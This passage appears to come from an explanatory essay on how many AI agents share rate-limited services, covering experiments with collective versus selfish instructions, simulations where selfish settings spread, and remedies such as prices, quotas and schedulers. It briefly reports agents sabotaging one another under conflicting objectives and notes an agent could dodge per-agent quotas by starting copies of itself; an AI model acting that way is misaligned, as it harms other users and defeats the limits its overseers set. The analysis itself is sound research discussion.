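The program could run in only one of the three languages, so no schedule could have satisfied all the objectives. But the agents could have avoided the sabotage, and the newer model's truces suggest that training affects how agents handle conflicts created by their instructions.

Instructions can also make agents more considerate without a toll. Willis and colleagues begin with the example of many AI assistants sharing a rate-limited service. The assistants decide too quickly for users to approve each decision, so users can only set a general direction. The researchers instructed three models to be either collective or selfish, and had them write strategies for simple games and then turn the strategies into code. Each model produced 512 strategies per game under each instruction.

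In one game, players can contribute a unit to a common fund, which is doubled and shared equally. Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies contributed in 68% of possible situations, and its selfish ones in 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The instruction to be collective or selfish had a large effect on every model, but some models' collective strategies contributed much more often than others'.

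Aiming for the group's benefit also didn't fully solve the coordination problem. In a second game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute, and further contributions are wasted. Groups did best when about half the strategies were collective, because groups with more collective strategies contributed too much. Similarly, considerate cars in Brown's example took a slower road without shortening anyone's trip.

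In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko used a game modelled on shared computing resources to test a more specific instruction, that agents consider what would happen if others acted on the same rule. Language models could do this to some extent, but the results depended on how the prompt described an agent that reasons this way.

The question suits copies of one model well, since they are likely to follow the same rule. However, the answer may be a probability instead of a single choice. For the nine agents choosing between two servers, the best common rule was to pick the larger server 74% of the time. An agent therefore has to reason correctly about the others and then make a random choice.

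Rivalry between developers or users could undo the benefits of considerate instructions. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not protect a shared resource, because organisations whose agents hold back soon lose out to those whose agents do not. Willis and colleagues simulated this pressure with 512 users, who could each choose a model and either a collective or a selfish instruction. In each of 2,000 rounds, their assistants played several games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared results with a randomly chosen peer and was more likely to copy that peer's settings if they had produced a higher score. The table includes a third game, in which players harvest a stock that can regrow. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

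| Game | Users with collective instructions, groups of 4 | Users with collective instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| At least half must contribute | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in the large groups, and welfare collapsed. One reason is that a player who contributes one unit to the common fund gets half a unit back in a group of four, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative players, who then do well and attract imitators. A popular AI service is more like the large groups, because each customer bears only a tiny part of the delay they cause.

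The simulation probably overstates the pressure on real companies. Its users care only about their scores, can find out how well others did and can switch freely, and it has no provider that could limit or charge the selfish players. The pressure also depends on how much a developer loses through restraint, since a developer has little reason to abandon restraint when the loss is small. When a random tenth of the autonomous cars in Ingolstadt became considerate, the resulting loss was indistinguishable from zero in Psarou and colleagues' results.

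A developer with a large market share also has more reason to make its model considerate, because many of the agents its model delays run on the same model. This works against the pressure to be selfish only if customers' complaints about delays affect how the developer trains the model. Instructions are therefore more reliable within one organisation than between competitors, where considerate behaviour probably needs enforcement.

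### Which remedies carry over

Marginal-cost prices should be easier to apply to servers than to roads, because a provider can measure its queue directly and estimate how much delay one more request would add. On the rack with 1,200 users, this delay costs about one cent if customers value their time at $20 an hour. With 400 users, one more user delays each of the others by only 0.5 milliseconds, or 0.2 seconds in total, so the charge should be one ninth as high.

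A variable price will change an agent's behaviour only if the agent or its program can read the price and has a reason to save money. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* also supports a role for prices. It argues that a world in which everyone has an agent will still need markets, although agents can find better matches by asking people what they want.

Variable prices can cause herding. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and many shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all move on to the next seller. The researchers suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, which would give sellers and regulators time to react. But a delay could also make the herding worse, because in Krall and colleagues' traffic model, drivers who acted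 on old information caused larger swings. If every agent waits for the same time, they may all still arrive together, only later and at a price that is no longer current. Delays of different lengths would spread the agents out.

Quotas carry over most easily, and AI companies already use them. They should apply to owners rather than individual agents, since an agent could otherwise get around its limit by starting copies of itself.

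Quotas alone cannot rule out an overload at busy times. Reid and colleagues also recommend automatic circuit breakers, which slow down or pause requests when total use passes certain thresholds. They recommend keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot exploit them, but a well-designed program that knew the thresholds could reduce its requests before total use reached them.

Random choice works for both vehicles and AI agents if conventional software makes it, as with Manhattan's cruising taxis. Language models are less dependable. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) concludes that they struggle to make the random choices some equilibria require unless another mechanism helps them. In the server experiment, giving each agent a different random number helped GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini spread their requests but had no effect on Claude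 Haiku. Ezaki and colleagues note that, across their experiments, the additions that helped were different for each agent, while those common to all agents kept their choices aligned. A warning about crowding that goes to every agent is therefore a poor substitute for separate random draws.

A central scheduler can do better than random choice because it can fill every available place exactly. It should also work better for computing than for taxis, since requests can go to any suitable server and the scheduler doesn't have to predict traffic on the way. Within one service, the provider already has the information and authority to run such a scheduler.

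Putting one language model in charge of others is different from using software to allocate jobs to servers. In some of Anthropic's game-building groups, one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest, but this made little difference to the results. Building a game requires judgements about what is worth making, while allocating jobs mainly requires counting free places, which conventional software does well.

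No scheduler has authority over all the companies whose agents share the internet. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on common rules, but its success would depend on the agents' instructions and each model's tendency to cooperate. A shared platform can instead make accepting a scheduler or a quota a condition of access. A public website has no contract with most of the agents that visit it, so it has to protect itself by limiting or blocking their requests.
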